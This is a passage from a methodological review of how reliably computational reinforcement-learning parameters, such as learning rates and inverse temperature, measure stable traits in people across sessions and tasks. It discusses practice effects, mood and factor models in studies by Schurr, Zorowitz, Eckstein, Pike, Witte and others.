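A clinic testing a new patient would usually have data from only one session and no group data to fit with it. Waltmann and colleagues suggest collecting a large reference sample and using it to set the prior for later patients, much as publishers of psychological tests collect norms. This would shrink each patient's estimate by a sensible amount, but if a patient differed from the reference population, it would pull their estimate towards the wrong average.

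## Practice, mood and other changes in the person

Even a perfect fitting method would give different estimates in two sessions if the person had changed in between. People improve at a task by doing it, and they may turn up tired, stressed or cheerful. These changes hardly matter for telling people apart if they affect everyone alike, but some alter who learns faster than whom.

### Shifts that everyone shares

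Suppose three people have inverse temperatures of 2, 4 and 6 in January, and practice adds 1 to each by February. Their order and the distances between them stay the same. If practice instead adds 3 to the first person's value and nothing to the others', the average shift is still 1, but the first two people swap places. Only the second kind of change makes January's scores a poor guide to how the three people compare in February.

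When everyone's parameter shifts by the same amount between sessions, the absolute-agreement ICC usually falls only a little. For example, if the consistency ICC is 0.50 and everyone's parameter rises by 0.4 standard deviations, the agreement ICC is about 0.46.

In the smartphone study, *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments*, 384 players completed 9,729 runs of 150 choices each, with up to 31 runs per person at least two hours apart. Over the runs, the loss learning rate fell and reward sensitivity rose, and neither trend was plausibly due to chance. Yet accounting for these trends raised the ICC of the loss learning rate only from 0.53 to 0.55 and left that of the win learning rate at 0.23. Similarly, two of the seven parameters in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* rose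 between sessions, as people came to expect more helpful advice and to rely on it more. These moderate shifts, of about 0.4 standard deviations, lowered the two parameters' ICCs by 0.02 and 0.03.

Value-guided exploration was an exception in one of the three bandit tasks in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks*. Its consistency ICC was 0.47 but its agreement ICC was lower, which suggests a larger shift. A correlation well above the ICC can also have causes other than a shared shift. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, the average value of one parameter rose from 0.58 to 0.77 between two visits, with a correlation of 0.71 and an ICC of 0.55. A rise of that size should lower the ICC by only about 0.03, so most of the gap must have another cause.

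Shared shifts matter more when researchers compare scores with a fixed standard, such as norms from a reference sample or a patient's own score before treatment. *Sensorimotor features of a reversal learning task bias decision behavior* (2026) reports that changing what participants perceive and how they respond shifts their behaviour but leaves the differences between people intact. It adds that working out an exact correction for every such influence is unrealistic. A clinic whose task differs slightly from the one used to set its norms could therefore misjudge every patient in the same direction.

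### Seven tasks a week for twelve weeks

With only two sessions, it is hard to tell a trend from a fluctuation. In *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* (2024), Schurr, Reznik and colleagues asked people to do seven online tasks a week, spread over three days, for 12 weeks. Each of those days began with 36 questions about mood and health. The researchers recruited 141 people and kept the 90 who had at least six weeks of data and no long gaps.

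Two of the tasks involve learning from reward. In the bandit task, people play 30 games, each with ten choices between two slot machines. Some machines always pay the same amount, while others vary. The model has three weights instead of a learning rate and an inverse temperature. They measure how much choices depend on the difference in the machines' estimated values, on how much more uncertain one machine is than the other (directed exploration), and on the total uncertainty about both.

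In the go/no-go task, the player sees one of four pictures and either presses a key or holds back. The player can win points on two of the pictures and lose points on the other two. In each pair, pressing is right for one picture and holding back is right for the other. The right response gets the better outcome 80% of the time. People tend to press when they could win points and hold back when they could lose them, even when that is the wrong response. Researchers call this a Pavlovian bias.

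Schurr and colleagues' model splits a person's parameter in week t into five parts:

parameter = baseline + p(1 − t^(−b)) + v × valence + a × arousal + noise

The practice term follows a power law that starts at zero in week 1 and approaches p, the largest change practice can produce. With b = 1, half of that change has happened by week 2, two thirds by week 3 and 92% by week 12. Valence (how positive the person feels) and arousal (how energetic or worked up they feel) come from the daily questions and are scaled relative to each person's usual state. The noise term covers the remaining variation.

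In the model, practice can eventually change everyone's parameter by the same percentage, but people can get there at different speeds, so their order can change. Suppose practice can raise a parameter by half. One person's parameter starts at 0.4 and rises quickly (b = 2.5), and another's starts at 0.5 and rises slowly (b = 0.2). By week 2 the first person's is higher, at 0.56 compared with 0.53, and in week 12 both are at 0.60.

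Schurr and colleagues calculated each parameter's ICC across all the weeks and how much of the parameter's change over time came from each source. They measured change by its standard deviation.

| Task and parameter | ICC | Share of movement from practice |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit: weight on value difference | 0.49 | 43% |
| Bandit: weight on relative uncertainty | 0.61 | 29% |
| Bandit: weight on total uncertainty | 0.62 | 48% |
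| Go/no-go: random responses | 0.45 | mostly noise |
| Go/no-go: Pavlovian bias | 0.48 | 23% |
| Go/no-go: general tendency to press | 0.66 | mostly noise |
| Go/no-go: impact of neutral outcomes | 0.65 | 52% |
| Go/no-go: learning rate | 0.90 | mostly noise |
| Go/no-go: impact of wins and losses | 0.99 | 51% |

The last column divides up the change within people, however small that change is. Practice accounts for half of the movement in the impact of wins and losses, but with an ICC of 0.99 there was hardly any movement to account for. The learning rate was also very stable, and most of what little variation it had was noise. (Parameters for risk and delay preferences, from two of the other tasks, were about as stable as this learning rate.)

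Practice effects continued after the first session. Both uncertainty weights in the bandit task jumped between the first and second weeks and then fluctuated, while the weight on value kept rising gradually. The practice effects also remained when Schurr and colleagues excluded the first week.

### Why the simulated ceiling was close to 1

Schurr and colleagues simulated 90 people whose parameters never changed, and the ICCs were near 1 for every parameter. The equivalent ceilings in Schaaf and colleagues' bandit task were between 0.63 and 0.86. The fitting method alone can produce a ceiling near 1, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that Schurr and colleagues' weekly tasks were that much more precise.

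The main model nests sessions within people. It gives each person an average and estimates how much the 12 weekly values vary around it. Simulated people with constant parameters have no real variation from week to week, so the estimate is close to zero and the model pulls all 12 of a person's values towards their average. The values become nearly identical, which gives an ICC near 1 even if a single week's choices would be a poor guide to that person's parameters.

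The nested model raises the real ICCs in a similar way. When the researchers refitted the data with a simpler model that ignored which sessions belonged to the same person, every ICC fell, most of them to below 0.5. For example, suppose that learning rates have a true variance of 0.04 between people and 0.01 within a person from week to week, and that measurement error adds a variance of 0.03. The ICC of the true values is 0.80. Fitting each session separately would give 0.50, and the nested model about 0.94, because it removes most of the noise and some of the real change. So the ICC of 0.90 for the go/no-go learning rate isn't comparable with the 0.60 that Mkrtchian and colleagues obtained for the reward learning rate in their restless bandit, where they fitted each session separately.

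Schurr and colleagues take the gap between the real ICCs and the ceiling as a sign of true change within people. As with Schaaf and colleagues' simulation, this inference holds only if people choose as the model describes, and there is some evidence that they didn't. The standard go/no-go model fitted the first week well, but it fitted the later weeks well only after the researchers changed it to count a neutral outcome as a reward when the alternative was a loss.

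### A shortcut in the go/no-go task

In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025) tried to improve this task after three earlier studies had found its reliability very low. In one of those studies, the Pavlovian bias correlated at only 0.10 between measurements taken 6 to 18 months apart.

In their version, the player watches robots roll into a scanner and decides whether to "repair" each one by pressing a key. A coloured light shows whether points can be won or lost. In the first experiment, 103 people saw eight robots, 30 times each, and were invited back after 3, 14 and 28 days. They responded correctly on 85% of trials on the first day and almost perfectly from then on. Their Pavlovian bias shrank, and their fitted sensitivity to rewards and punishments nearly tripled. Their reported mood and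 anxiety barely changed, so practice is the more likely explanation.

Zorowitz and colleagues suspect that participants used a shortcut. The robots came in sets of four, one of each type, so a player who had worked out that one "winning" robot needed repairing could deduce that the other didn't, without learning from that robot's rewards. Several participants said they had done something like this, and responses got faster from session to session. Schurr and colleagues' pictures also came in sets of four with one of each type, so their participants could have used a similar shortcut.

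In the redesigned experiment, a second group of 110 people saw 24 robots, each only 8, 10 or 12 times, in small batches that didn't always contain one of each type. People could no longer infer anything about one robot from what they knew about another, and each robot disappeared before most people had mastered it. Accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower than in the first experiment, and the improvement after the first day was 5.6 points smaller.

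The lowest reliability was 0.379 in the first experiment, and the range was 0.696 to 0.989 in the second. Averaged over pairs of sessions, the rank correlations were:

| Parameter | Standard design | Redesigned task |
|---|---|---|
| Reward sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Punishment sensitivity | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Reward learning rate | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Punishment learning rate | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Approach bias (pressing for reward) | 0.40 | 0.71 |
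| Avoidance bias (holding back from loss) | 0.47 | 0.69 |

The size of the practice effect didn't predict which parameters were unreliable. Reward sensitivity changed a great deal in the first experiment and still correlated at 0.90. The punishment learning rate shifted more in the redesigned task than in the standard one, but its reliability stayed about the same. A ceiling effect probably caused the low reliability. Once nearly everyone responds correctly from the first few trials, their choices contain little information about how fast they learn or how strong their biases are.

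As Zorowitz and colleagues define the ICC, two unrelated sessions would score 0.5. The correlations are therefore a safer guide to stability than the ICCs in the first experiment, which look better at 0.65 to 0.69 for the three weakest parameters.

The second experiment suggests that people's reward learning rates seemed to change from one week to the next in the first experiment mostly because of flaws in the test. Reliability within a single session showed a similar pattern across the two experiments, which also points to better measurement rather than steadier people. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also changed the colours and timing, and recruited the two groups seven months apart. They fitted sessions together in one model, which can raise reliability figures, but they did so in both experiments. They also caution that the new version of the test may be too hard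 for children or patients.

### Early sessions and lucky sequences

People need different amounts of time to understand a task. Williams and colleagues point out that participants in a reversal task may still be working out its structure after two sessions, which limits how reliable their scores can be. In the smartphone game, the correlation between a player's parameters in one run and their average over the other runs rose until about the seventh run and then levelled off. Most retest studies stop after the second session, so they may be measuring people when they are least consistent. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest adding a familiarisation session before the first measured one.

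Repeated sessions also help because their errors average out. If a player's fluctuations are independent from run to run, an ICC of 0.23 for one run implies a reliability of about 0.68 for the average of seven runs and 0.90 for the average of 31. The average describes a player's typical learning rate well, though the rate in any one run may be far from it.

Part of the variation could come from luck. In the smartphone game, the odds drifted differently in every run, so people had somewhat different outcomes to learn from each time. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether the sequence of outcomes affects fitted parameters. Its models predict people's mood ratings rather than their choices. In the best-fitting model, mood depends mainly on a baseline and a running total of good and bad feedback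 in which older feedback counts for less.

To control the feedback, researchers invented puzzles that look like an intelligence test but have no single right answer. Participants believed the feedback depended on their answers, but the researchers had fixed it in advance. Two weeks later, half of the participants got the same sequence of feedback again and the other half got a different one. The weight of feedback on mood correlated across sessions at 0.77 with the same sequence and 0.59 with a different one. For baseline mood, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.45.

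Carrillo and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups and concluded that the sequence has little influence. But with about 56 people in each group, a gap between 0.77 and 0.59 has a p-value of roughly 0.08, so a moderate influence remains possible. These tasks also required no learning. Luck could matter more in a bandit task, where people's choices determine which outcomes they see.

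### Mood

Schaaf and colleagues asked participants in both sessions how tired, happy, hungry, stressed, awake, worried, bored and relaxed they felt, and reduced the answers to three scores for stress, wakefulness and happiness. In the bandit task, people had higher loss learning rates when they reported more stress and lower ones when they reported more happiness. The gain learning rate was not linked to stress or happiness in that task, and neither learning rate was linked to them in the reversal task.

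This is weak evidence. Three mood scores, two learning rates and two tasks make 12 tests, so the chance of at least one false positive is close to even. The links were significant with two of the fitting methods but not with maximum likelihood. They were also small. On the scale such regressions normally use, one extra unit of stress would raise a loss learning rate from 0.25 to about 0.29. Earlier research cited in *Sensorimotor features of a reversal learning task bias decision behavior* found that stress lowers learning rates, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

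Schurr and colleagues had many more sessions per person and found that valence was linked to only 3 of their 19 parameters, none of them a learning rate. In a better mood, people made fewer random responses in the go/no-go task and explored uncertain machines less in the bandit, but their choices between immediate and delayed rewards became more random.

Learning may also influence mood. *Mood-As-Momentum* (2026), a symposium at the Association for Psychological Science's annual convention, describes a four-week mobile experiment in which stronger learning from reward and punishment predicted later changes in mood. If learning does affect mood, a correlation between mood and a learning rate on the same day wouldn't show which changed first.

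### The unexplained rest

In the advice-taking study, three of the seven parameters had recovery ICCs of only about 0.5, so measurement noise alone would have made them unreliable. But the baseline learning rate had a recovery ICC of 0.96 and still had a retest ICC below 0.5. Practice accounted for little, so most of the gap between those two figures has no known cause.

A few unusual people can lower a parameter's estimated stability. One parameter measures how much faster people learn when they perceive their environment as more changeable. Its intraclass correlation (ICC) rose from 0.04 to 0.40 when the researchers removed four influential participants.

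A large part of the change over time is also unexplained in Schurr and colleagues' data. For the weight on relative uncertainty in the bandit task, practice accounted for 29% of the change and valence for about 6%, leaving roughly 65% unexplained. These shares are based on standard deviations, which make small sources look larger than shares of variance would. If the remaining 65% is nearly all noise, practice explains about 16% of the variance over time and valence less than 1%.

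In the smartphone study, the mood questions had ICCs between 0.30 and 0.52, much like the learning parameters. This similarity doesn't show that the remainder is due to "state", meaning passing conditions such as mood, motivation or tiredness, because two measures can be equally changeable without changing together.

The remainder could include individual practice effects. Some people may have found a shortcut that others missed, and with two sessions the resulting change can't be distinguished from measurement error. The remainder also includes any measurement error that recovery tests miss because real people depart from the model. Some real effects of mood may also be mistaken for noise. In their model, Schurr and colleagues assume that mood changes everyone's parameter by the same proportion, so if good moods made half the participants more careful and the other half more careless, the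 estimated effect would be almost zero.

Comparisons within a session, like those in Loosen and colleagues' bucket task, can show that something about the person or their approach differed between sessions. To call that difference a state, researchers would also need to measure a possible cause, such as sleep or stress, before each session and show that the same person's parameter changes with it in sessions that weren't used to find the link. Deliberately changing the possible cause, for example by keeping people awake, would give stronger evidence. The advice-taking researchers suggest that state explains most of their remainder, but they acknowledge that they collected no data on mood, motivation or energy to check this.

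## Comparing the same person across different tasks

Researchers test whether a learning rate is stable across tasks by giving the same people several learning tasks and fitting a model to their choices in each. The best learning rate depends on the task, so a difference between a person's fitted values doesn't necessarily mean that the person is inconsistent.

### The best learning rate for each task

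Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, calculate the ideal learning rate with the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy readings:

learning rate = (V + D) / (V + D + N)

V is the learner's current uncertainty about an option's average payoff, D is how much that average drifts from one trial to the next, and N is how much single outcomes scatter around it, all expressed as variances. The ideal learning rate rises with drift, because old outcomes go out of date, and falls with noise, because any single outcome may be far from the average.

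If the player picks an option on every trial, V soon settles at a constant level, and so does the learning rate. In Witte and colleagues' restless bandit, the average payoffs drift with a standard deviation of 2.8 points per trial, and single outcomes scatter with a standard deviation of 4. The ideal learning rate is then roughly 0.50. Other settings give very different answers:

| Drift per trial | Noise in each outcome | Ideal learning rate |
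|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 2.8 | 8 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0.16 |
| none | 4 | keeps falling |

When an option's average payoff stays the same, a player who starts with no idea of its worth should estimate it by averaging the outcomes so far. This means using a learning rate of 1 for the first outcome, 1/2 for the second and 1/20 for the twentieth. A standard model replaces these declining rates with one fixed learning rate, α, so the best value of α depends partly on the number of trials.

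Even a perfect learner would have different learning rates in different tasks, so it matters whether a study looks for agreement in rank or in absolute value. If everyone's learning rate is higher in one task by a similar amount, people keep their order, and a trait requires only this agreement in rank. A researcher who knew the typical learning rate for each task could still predict a person's rate in one from their rate in the other. Agreement in absolute value could even be a bad sign, since a person who used the same learning rate in a stable task and a changeable one would be doing badly in at least one of them.

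### Three tasks in one session

In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein and colleagues (2022) gave three learning tasks to 291 people aged 8 to 30 in a single visit. They analysed the 247 who completed all three and performed well enough in each.

In the butterfly task, participants learn which of two flowers each of four butterflies prefers. The preferences never change, but choosing the right flower is rewarded only most of the time, and choosing the wrong one is sometimes rewarded. In the box task, a type of reversal task, one of two boxes gives a gold coin 75% of the time and the other never does, and the rewarded box switches without warning. In the alien-language task, participants learn which of three keys goes with each picture, in blocks of two to five pictures. The right key always earns a point and a wrong key never does.

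The researchers compared several models for each task and kept the best. The table gives the average parameters, with standard deviations in brackets. "Loss" here means only that the person received no reward.

| Task | Gain learning rate (α+) | Loss learning rate (α−) | Choice noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly | 0.22 (0.09) | fixed at 0 | 1/β = 0.095 |
| Box | 0.77 (0.11) | 0.62 (0.14) | 1/β = 0.33 |
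| Alien language | 0.07 (0.18) | 0.03 (0.13) | 2.5% random choices |

The same people's learning rates fell into largely separate ranges in the three tasks. All the parameters varied more between tasks than between people within a task. Choice noise also differed greatly, with an inverse temperature of about 10 in the butterfly task and about 3 in the box task. (The third task's model measures noise on a different scale.)

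Eckstein and colleagues suggest that people adapt to what each task demands, and they cite earlier experiments in which people learned more slowly in stable settings than in changeable ones. This explains why α+ was higher in the box task, where the coins move, than in the butterfly task. But it doesn't explain the low learning rate in the alien-language task, which averaged 0.07. Feedback in that task is never misleading, so N is zero and the ideal learning rate is 1.

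The difference between the models probably explains this. Eckstein and colleagues added a working-memory component only to the alien-language model. This component learns a correct answer after one trial and soon forgets it. It accounts for most of the quick learning, so α+ describes only the slow learning that remains. The butterfly model has no such component, so its α+ covers both. A reviewer asked whether a working-memory model might suit the butterfly task too. The researchers replied that they couldn't fit one, because the task always has four butterflies and fitting the model requires the number of items to vary.

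### Opposite age trends for learning from losses

The loss learning rate developed differently in the two tasks that measured it. In the box task, it fell through childhood to its lowest point at about age 13 to 15, then rose. In the alien-language task, it rose into early adulthood. A researcher who used only one of these tasks could have concluded that teenagers learn either less or more from failure than younger children do, depending on the task.

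A miss carries different information in the two tasks. In the alien-language task, it proves that the key was wrong. In the box task, it may not mean the box was wrong, because even the correct box is empty 25% of the time. If a player is 95% sure that the coins are on the left and the left box is empty, they should still be 83% sure. A second miss in a row should lower their confidence to about 50%. A good player therefore updates strongly after a miss in the alien-language task and weakly in the box task, and Eckstein and colleagues suggest that the age trends reflect this difference.

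This explanation fits the trends better than it fits the averages. By the same reasoning, α− should be higher in the alien-language task than in the box task, but on average it was far lower (0.03 compared with 0.62). The alien-language model also calculates α− by multiplying α+ by a bias parameter. Since α+ rose with age in all three tasks, some of the rise in α− may come from the rise in α+.

### How well people kept their rank

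To measure agreement in rank, Eckstein and colleagues standardised each parameter within its task and used it to predict the matching parameter in another task, controlling for age. Without that control, parameters could agree across tasks just because older participants did better at everything. The resulting coefficients work much like correlations:

| Pair of tasks | Choice noise | α+ | α− | Forgetting |
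|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly and box | 0.28 | 0.13 | | |
| Butterfly and alien language | 0.19 | 0.23 | | 0.10 (n.s.) |
| Box and alien language | 0.04 (n.s.) | −0.07 (n.s.) | −0.12 (n.s.) | |

"N.s." marks results that could easily be due to chance, although the −0.12 came close to significance (p = 0.058). Choice noise and the gain learning rate carried over weakly between the butterfly task and each of the other two, but neither did between the box and alien-language tasks.

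These coefficients are too small to be much use for predicting an individual's parameters. For example, if one person's α+ in the butterfly task is 0.31, a standard deviation above average, and another's is 0.13, a standard deviation below, the best guesses for their α+ in the box task are 0.78 and 0.76. Using their butterfly-task values as the guesses would be much worse, because both values are more than four standard deviations below the box-task average.

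According to the abstract of Eckstein and colleagues' paper, learning rates showed no evidence of generalising. That is right for α− but too strong for α+, and the paper's discussion describes some of the α+ results as convincing. During review, the journal's editors asked Eckstein and colleagues to give the results for α+ and the inverse temperature more weight in the abstract and title. The editors also objected to the implication that researchers expect absolute learning rates to match across tasks.

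### A ceiling for agreement across tasks

Low agreement could come from noisy estimates, so Eckstein and colleagues also simulated people who kept the same relative position in every task. They averaged each participant's relative positions across tasks and converted that average to each task's scale. A simulated person one standard deviation above average would have an α+ of 0.31 in the butterfly task and 0.88 in the box task. The simulated people's raw learning rates therefore differed between tasks much as the real ones did, so the simulation gives a ceiling only for agreement in relative position.

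When the researchers fitted the simulated choices, every parameter predicted its counterpart in the other tasks. The correlations from people's actual choices were significantly lower than the simulated ones in six of eight comparisons. The exceptions were α+ between the butterfly and box tasks, and choice noise between the butterfly and alien-language tasks.

Eckstein and colleagues describe those two as having reached the ceiling, but this is weaker evidence of consistency than it sounds. The coefficient for α+ between the butterfly and box tasks was only 0.13. If that can't be distinguished from perfect consistency, the ceiling for this pair was probably low or imprecise, and the comparison is weak evidence for or against consistency. The six shortfalls are more informative, and the true gaps may be larger, because averaging people's positions across tasks tends to make the simulated people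 more alike than the real ones, which lowers the ceiling.

This ceiling, like the retest ceilings, depends on people choosing as the models describe. If each task's model leaves out something different, the estimates will be biased in different ways, which could hide some real consistency between tasks.

The order of the tasks could also have created some of the agreement. Everyone did the alien-language task first, then the butterfly task, then the box task. The pairs of tasks that agreed were consecutive, while the pair that didn't was separated by the butterfly task. Eckstein and colleagues attribute the pattern to similarity, which is plausible because the butterfly task shares more features with each of the other two than they share with each other. But attention and tiredness also change less between consecutive tasks, which would produce the same pattern.

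The agreement in α+ may also partly result from the agreement in choice noise, as Eckstein and colleagues acknowledge. The two parameters trade off within a task, so if someone chooses noisily in both tasks, their fitted learning rate may be distorted in both. If α+ and noise correlated at −0.5 within each task, a correlation of 0.28 in noise between tasks would by itself produce a correlation of 0.07 in α+ (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.28), about half of the 0.13 found between the butterfly and box tasks.

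People may carry something broader than either parameter from task to task. Eckstein and colleagues combined 15 parameters with 39 measures of behaviour to find the main ways participants differed. The largest difference accounted for 25% of the variance and ranged from people who were accurate and quick to people who missed trials and responded slowly. High α+ and low noise went with good performance in every task, while high α− went with good performance in the alien-language task but poor performance in the box task. People's working-memory parameters in the alien-language task also partly predicted their α+ in the butterfly task.

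### Five reward tasks and 548 people

Pike and colleagues, whose two-week retest found fair to good reliability for most parameters, carried out a much larger comparison across tasks. They tested 548 adults in the UK, aged 18 to 80, in online sessions of about 70 minutes. Each person did five tasks:

- a restless bandit like Mkrtchian and colleagues' four-box task
- an "explore" task with two slot machines, in 30 blocks of ten choices
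- a gambling task, with 45 choices between a sure amount and a 50/50 gamble
- an effort task, in which people accept or refuse demanding number-sorting work for one to four points
- a reward-bias task, in which people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, and one of the two answers pays more often

Nearly all the parameters recovered well from simulated choices. Recovery was weakest for reward sensitivity in the reward-bias task, where true and recovered values had a correlation of 0.46. Before collecting the data, the researchers registered that they would compare the learning rates and the parameters that work like an inverse temperature.

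Only the parameters that work like an inverse temperature showed any relation across tasks. The strongest correlation was between the restless bandit and the explore task, at 0.23 in absolute value (the sign is negative only because one parameter runs in the opposite direction). When the researchers fitted both tasks in one joint model to remove the effect of measurement noise, the correlation rose to 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.43. They treat 0.35 as an upper bound, and even then the two parameters share only 12% of their variance. This pair was also the most strongly correlated of several, so chance probably raised the figure a little.

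The study is weaker evidence about learning rates. Only the restless bandit and the reward-bias task had them, and the rates from one task were unrelated to those from the other. But the researchers had told participants which answer was rewarded more often in the reward-bias task, so there was little left to learn. Most of that task's parameters were also inconsistent on retest, so they couldn't be expected to correlate with parameters from other tasks.

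Pike and colleagues also looked for groups of parameters that vary together across people. They found four, one of them for inverse temperature but none for learning rate. They then used the retest data to compare this grouping, which was based on psychological meaning, with a simpler one that put each task's parameters together. The first grouping fitted no better than the second, and neither fitted well.

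Weak agreement across situations also occurs in models other than learning models. Wall, Gunawan and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Relationships Between Cognitive Processes Across Tasks, Contexts, and Time*, developed a joint model of this kind for quick decisions, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. In one example, 19 people judged the direction of moving dots in a laboratory and later did the same task in a brain scanner. The correlations between the two settings averaged 0.33 for the threshold parameters and 0.42 for the speed at which evidence built up. These figures are very imprecise with only 19 people, but they are low even though the task was identical. Wall and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lerche and Voss in which parameters from two different tasks correlated weakly in the first session and more strongly in the second, so people may need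 some practice before the parameters reflect their own habits.

### Three bandit tasks, six weeks apart

Eckstein et al. and Pike et al. compared tasks within a single session, so a person's alertness or effort that day could have made their results on different tasks agree. Witte et al. repeated all their tasks after six weeks. They invited back 236 people who had passed their checks, and 175 completed the second session and passed again.

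All three tasks are bandits. In the Horizon task, players are told which of two slot machines to pick for the first four choices, then choose freely either once or six times. The two-armed bandit has 30 rounds of ten choices, and the average payoffs of one machine, both or neither may drift. The restless bandit has 200 choices among four machines whose average payoffs all drift.

Witte and colleagues estimated value-guided and directed exploration, but they didn't fit a learning rate in any of the tasks. For the two-armed and restless bandits, they calculated it from the Kalman formula, using the drift and noise they had built into each task. For the Horizon task, they used the plain average of the outcomes from the dictated choices. These models assume everybody learns in the same near-ideal way and that people differ only in how they choose.

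The individual parameters had poor reliability over the six weeks, with consistency ICCs of about 0.1 to 0.5. Directed exploration correlated at 0.39 between the two-armed and restless bandits, but at only 0.12 and 0.17 between the Horizon task and each of these bandits. Value-guided exploration correlated at −0.17 between the two bandits, although in both tasks it should measure how closely a person's choices follow value.

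A much simpler measure, the share of trials on which a person switched to a different machine, did better. Its ICCs were 0.56 to 0.69, and its correlations across tasks were 0.36 to 0.49, about as high as those among three working-memory tests in the same study. People were therefore consistent in some way that the models failed to capture.

One cause was redundancy in the two-armed bandit's model. Besides value-guided exploration, the model included random exploration, the tendency to choose less predictably when total uncertainty is high. The variables behind the two parameters were highly correlated in this task (0.83 to 0.94), so either parameter could account for the same behaviour. In recovery tests, the two parameters correlated at −0.79. The random-exploration parameter accounted for nearly all the behaviour that either could explain, and the group's average value-guided exploration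 was almost exactly zero.

The Horizon task had a different problem. Its parameters are differences between the rounds with six free choices and the rounds with one, and differences are hard to measure reliably. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of what is stable about the person and keeps the noise from both. If the scores in each type of round have a reliability of 0.60 and correlate at 0.45, the reliability of their difference is only (0.60 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.27.

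### A factor shared by the three bandits

Witte and colleagues then simplified the models. They dropped random exploration from the two-armed bandit and used only the rounds with six free choices from the Horizon task. On average, this didn't make the single parameters more reliable. In the Horizon task, the ICC of value-guided exploration rose from 0.11 to 0.61, and the ICC of directed exploration fell from 0.30 to 0.18.

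However, agreement between tasks improved, so they could estimate a latent factor for value-guided exploration, which represents what the tasks' parameters have in common. They modeled each task's parameter as the sum of a part that comes from this factor and a part that is either peculiar to that task or noise. The correlations between each task's parameter and the factor, called loadings, were 0.60 for the Horizon task, 0.54 for the two-armed bandit and 0.70 for the restless bandit.

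The factor was far more stable than any single parameter, with a correlation of 0.78 over six weeks. This is probably the best evidence so far that something in these models is a trait, because the factor spans three tasks and a good or bad day could not explain a correlation over six weeks.

The factor for directed exploration was less convincing. Its loadings were 0.89 for the restless bandit, 0.44 for the two-armed bandit and only 0.14 for the Horizon task, so it mostly reflected the restless bandit. A model with both kinds of exploration worked only with the second session's data. Participants tended to avoid uncertain options in the restless bandit, although seeking them out would have earned them more.

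### Consistent strategies across nine conditions

Szlak, Aberg and Paz (2021), in *Suboptimal and trait-like reinforcement learning strategies correlate with midbrain encoding*, make a similar case from a single session. They analysed data from 71 people who learned which of two shapes was better in each of nine conditions, with 50 choices per condition. The better shape gave the better outcome 65%, 75% or 85% of the time, and the stakes were winning one point, winning three points or losing one point.

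In a task like this, the best strategy is to find the better shape and always choose it, which researchers call maximising. Many people instead choose a shape about as often as it gives a reward. If it does so 75% of the time, they pick it on about 75% of trials, which earns them fewer rewards than maximising.

Szlak and colleagues' model directly updates p, the probability of choosing a shape, without using values or an inverse temperature. A win moves p towards 1 by a fraction α of the remaining distance. A miss lowers p by (1 − λ)αp, where λ is the extent to which the person ignores misses. The other shape's probability changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

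At λ = 0, misses count as much as wins, and a miss on one shape has the same effect as a win on the other. A shape that wins 75% of the time therefore raises p on 75% of trials and lowers it on the other 25%, whichever shape the person picks. The average change is α(0.75 − p), so p settles around 0.75, and the person matches. At λ = 1, misses have no effect. The better shape wins more often, so p keeps rising until the person nearly always chooses it.

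The researchers fitted λ separately in each condition and assessed its consistency with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic psychologists use to check whether the items in a questionnaire measure the same thing. Alpha was 0.796, which is respectable, and they conclude that learning strategy is trait-like.

But Cronbach's alpha measures the reliability of the average of all nine estimates, and it rises with the number of items. For nine items, an alpha of 0.796 corresponds to a typical correlation of only about 0.30 between two conditions. This agrees with Szlak and colleagues' finding that a single dimension explained 38.5% of the variance in λ, since an average correlation of 0.30 would give about 38%. Estimates from 50 choices are noisy, so the underlying consistency must be higher than 0.30. Still, the nine conditions were versions of one task, with the same format and unchanging odds, and were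 all completed in one session. Szlak and colleagues didn't retest anyone, and they report Cronbach's alpha for λ, not for the learning rate.

Brain scans provide some support for λ beyond the choice data. Sixty of the original participants did the task in a scanner. Activity in a midbrain region rich in dopamine cells followed negative prediction errors more closely in people who matched than in people who maximised. The researchers calculated those prediction errors from the same fitted model, though, so this evidence isn't fully independent.

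### Testing the case for a trait

The factor's stability of 0.78 is a correlation with measurement error removed, like the correlations from inside a joint model, so it doesn't apply to a score that a researcher could calculate for a person. Given the loadings, the sum of the three tasks' standardised parameters would measure the factor with a reliability of about 0.64. The factor alone would make these sums correlate at about 0.50 (0.64 × 0.78) over six weeks. Stable habits specific to each task could raise that correlation somewhat.

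Witte and colleagues also chose their simplifications after seeing how badly the original models performed. The changes are sensible, and other researchers could easily have recommended them in advance, but nobody has yet shown that the same steps produce an equally stable factor in new participants. A single factor can reproduce almost any three positive correlations exactly, so finding one from three measures is weak evidence by itself. The evidence that matters is the factor's stability over time, which comes from a larger model that fit the data well.

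It is less clear what the factor measures. Because the models assume near-ideal learning, they cannot represent a slow learner. Someone who updates too slowly will often choose options that an ideal learner would already have given up on, and in the fitted model these choices will look as if they were made with little regard for value. The factor could therefore combine speed of learning with consistency of choice, so it can't show that either is stable by itself.

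The factor may also reflect general ability. It correlated at 0.37 with a factor for working memory, which was more stable, at 0.91. Witte and colleagues consider this correlation high and question whether exploration measures add anything to tests of performance. But the two factors share only 14% of their variance, so working memory alone leaves most of the first factor unexplained. Motivation and attention could account for some of the rest. In simulations of all three tasks, stronger value-guided exploration earned more reward, up to a point, so people who try harder to earn the bonus should score higher on the first factor.

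Similar doubts apply to the other two studies. The main dimension behind Szlak and colleagues' λ correlated at 0.67 with accuracy, and people in Eckstein and colleagues' data differed most in how well they did the tasks. In all three studies, part of what looks like a trait could be a tendency to do well in experiments. That tendency may well be stable, but researchers could measure it without a learning model.

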